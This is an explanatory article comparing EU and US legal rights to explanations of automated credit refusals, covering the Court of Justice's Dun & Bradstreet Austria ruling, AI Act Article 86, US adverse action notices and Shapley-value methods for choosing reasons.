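In the European Union, a person affected by a fully automated decision, such as a refusal of credit, can demand an explanation of it. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to disclose its main reasons.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

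### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

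In 2019, an Austrian court ruled against the company. CK had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which the court considered too little for her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done enough, so CK challenged their decision in the city's administrative court.

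The explanation also seemed unfaithful. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, but the actual check had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list was close to a comprehensive explanation:

- the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
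- the value CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The judges began with the wording, which differs between the EU's languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish, while the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The judges treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish text uses a word for "principles".

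They then considered the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court of Justice concluded that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. In particular:

- Sending the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough. Nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
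- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.
- The complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain it.
- A national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If Dun & Bradstreet's actual check differed from the one it had described to CK, the company must explain how the actual check reached its result. The judges left the Vienna court to apply these principles to her case.

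The Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the matching sentence of the judgment. Under its wording, the person must be able to understand how the system used their data, as well as which data it used. The press release isn't binding, but its reading of the judgment is reasonable, since a bare list of inputs would hardly explain a procedure.

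### Trade secrets

A company can't withhold an explanation just by claiming that it contains a trade secret or other people's personal data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

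This arrangement allows two explanations of the same decision. The lender in the running example could withhold its weights from the applicant but give them to a judge, who could confirm that the applicant's score was 20. The judge could also detect a mismatch like the one in CK's case, which an applicant with only a short explanation might never notice.

### Comprehensiveness, contrast and depth in the ruling

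The ruling limits comprehensiveness. A company must provide the relevant information, but disclosing everything doesn't meet that duty. It could still send a formula along with a plain explanation. The lending rule has only three terms, so the objection to complex formulas may not apply to it.

The user studies partly support this limit. In the apartment study, extra detail seemed to hinder people making quick estimates, but in the music study it seemed to help people who had more time. An applicant preparing a legal challenge with an expert's help may be more like the people in the music study and might benefit from the detail the judges considered unintelligible.

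The ruling supports contrast by approving explanations based on changed data, such as "with an income of 50,000, we would have approved the loan". However, the judges didn't specify how many changes a company should describe, or which ones. A statement about income alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the applicant wouldn't learn that the lender also used time in the job and missed payments.

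How deep an explanation must go is still unclear. The word "principles" suggests something more general than a single case, which fits Buijsman's account of depth, but in practice it might be enough to show how a few changes to one applicant's data would have changed the result. The Vienna court had also asked whether companies must disclose the origin of a score's parameters or input variables, but the judges gave one general answer that doesn't mention origin. A lender therefore can't be sure whether it has to explain why a missed payment lowers a score by 10 points, which is the kind of depth Sheh and Monteath mean.

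### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

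Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that this restriction may limit the provision's practical effect. Article 86 could matter most when a person makes the final decision. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant 35 points and refers the case to a loan officer, who refuses the loan. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply, but Article 86 covers any decision based on the system's output.

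It is less clear when people can start using this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 86 unchanged, but postponed the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said one reason was that technical standards were late. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

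A transitional rule also suggests that the right will have little effect on credit decisions before December 2027. If a privately used high-risk system is already in service by then, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this means a lender that keeps its present model unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

The article doesn't mention contrasts or changed data. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues consider it highly desirable that people refused a loan or a job learn what they could change.

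### The American rule

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, in a document called an adverse action notice, since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. A lender may first tell applicants that they have a right to request the reasons. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the regulation's list of sample forms, which includes one for this purpose.

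According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their applications or correct errors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, a blog post by a compliance trainer, generally recommends disclosing every reason. The lender must describe the factors it actually considered and can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the key factors that lowered the score, as the Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal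 Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

Lenders do not have to use any particular method to choose the reasons, but the official interpretation gives two examples. One method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants instead. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant, using invented averages.

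| | Income | Time in job | Missed payments | Two largest shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 10 | −20 | – |
| Average at or just above the passing score | 34 | 18 | −10 | Missed payments (10), time in job (8) |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 15 | −12 | Income (12), missed payments (8) |

Two lenders using the same scoring rule could therefore give the same person different reasons for a refusal, and each could be following an official example.

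The duty to give reasons remained in force through the regulatory changes of 2025 and 2026. The CFPB confirmed in 2022 that the duty applies fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but that the law and the official interpretation of the notice rule stayed in place.

A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and leaves the duty to give reasons unchanged. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, it removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes.

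### Choosing reasons with Shapley values

A complex model has no list of points from which a lender can read off the reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues analysed the procedure to find out which of its choices the law supports. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
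2. Choose a reference profile, which describes an applicant the model would approve.
3. Starting from the reference profile, switch the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the score.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors. The average change for each factor is its baseline Shapley value.
5. Report the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

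For the lending rule, the order makes no difference, because each factor always adds or subtracts the same number of points. The choice of reference profile does affect which reasons are given. If the reference is the average applicant near the passing score, the two main reasons are missed payments and time in the job, as in the table. If it is the typical successful applicant described at the beginning, who earns 45,000, the largest shortfalls are 20 points for missed payments and 15 for income, so the notice would cite income instead of time in the job.

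Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, so the standard for approval is the natural comparison. It also helps applicants see where they fell short. One of the two official methods uses this comparison, but the other compares the applicant with everyone who applied, so the law permits a reference near the passing score but doesn't require one. Nair and colleagues' procedure also allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

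It is harder to say how the procedure should treat interacting factors. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency (late payment of debts) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
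|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Whichever of the two interacting factors comes second in the order receives all 4 points. Each comes second half the time, so each averages 2 points. A notice with two reasons would therefore cite delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the interacting factors would help more. If the applicant's records showed the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would not prompt them to check it.

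Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the model adds 4 points if either factor is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give neither factor any weight, while the Shapley method would give each a value of 2. The two cases are like AND and OR gates in circuits, where testing one part at a time can also mislead.

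Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if principal reasons are the factors that contributed most to the gap between the applicant and the reference profile. The official interpretation does not require that definition. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the procedure needs a further argument for it, especially since one purpose of the notice is to help people find errors. They leave other parts of the procedure for later work.

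### Two notices for the same applicant

A European explanation for the refused applicant might be:

> We decided your application automatically, using your income (30,000), time in your current job (two years) and missed payments (two). Higher income and more time in the job count in your favour, and missed payments count against you. We would have approved the loan if you had earned 50,000, had been in your job for six years or had missed no payments.

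An American notice could be much shorter. Besides standard legal information, it might contain only this:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are:
> - missed payments
> - length of time in current job

The American lender chose two reasons by comparing the applicant with others near the passing score, but it could have listed all three factors. The European example is also only one possible answer, and the judges did not prescribe its form.

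| Information | European explanation | American notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the model used | All three items | Two of the three |
| Whether each item helped or hurt | In general terms | Only that the two reasons hurt |
| What would have brought approval | Three possible changes | Not stated |
| Weights and passing score | Not stated | Not stated |
| How past loans produced the weights | Not stated | Not stated |

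The American notice is sound, but it gives the applicant little help in deciding what to do next. After two more years in the job, the applicant would score 30 + 20 − 20 = 30, and the lender would refuse again. The applicant also couldn't learn from the notice that a higher income would have been enough. The notice is easy to read, though, and lenders must send one whether a person or an algorithm made the decision to refuse.

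The European explanation is more contrastive and more comprehensive, and it reveals more of the rule than it seems to. Because each of the three changes makes up the same shortfall, an applicant who assumes that the model simply adds up points can work out that one missed payment counts as much as two years in the job or 10,000 in income. A lender might therefore claim that even these few sentences disclose a trade secret. With a more complex model, the same reasoning could mislead the applicant about the rule.

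Both laws also limit a lender's freedom to hide an awkward reason. The lender that Martens and colleagues imagined, for example, concealed from a woman that its model would have approved her if she had been a man. The GDPR would require an explanation that let her see that the model used her sex. An American notice would have to list her sex if it was a principal reason, but might leave it out if the lender's method ranked it below the reasons reported.
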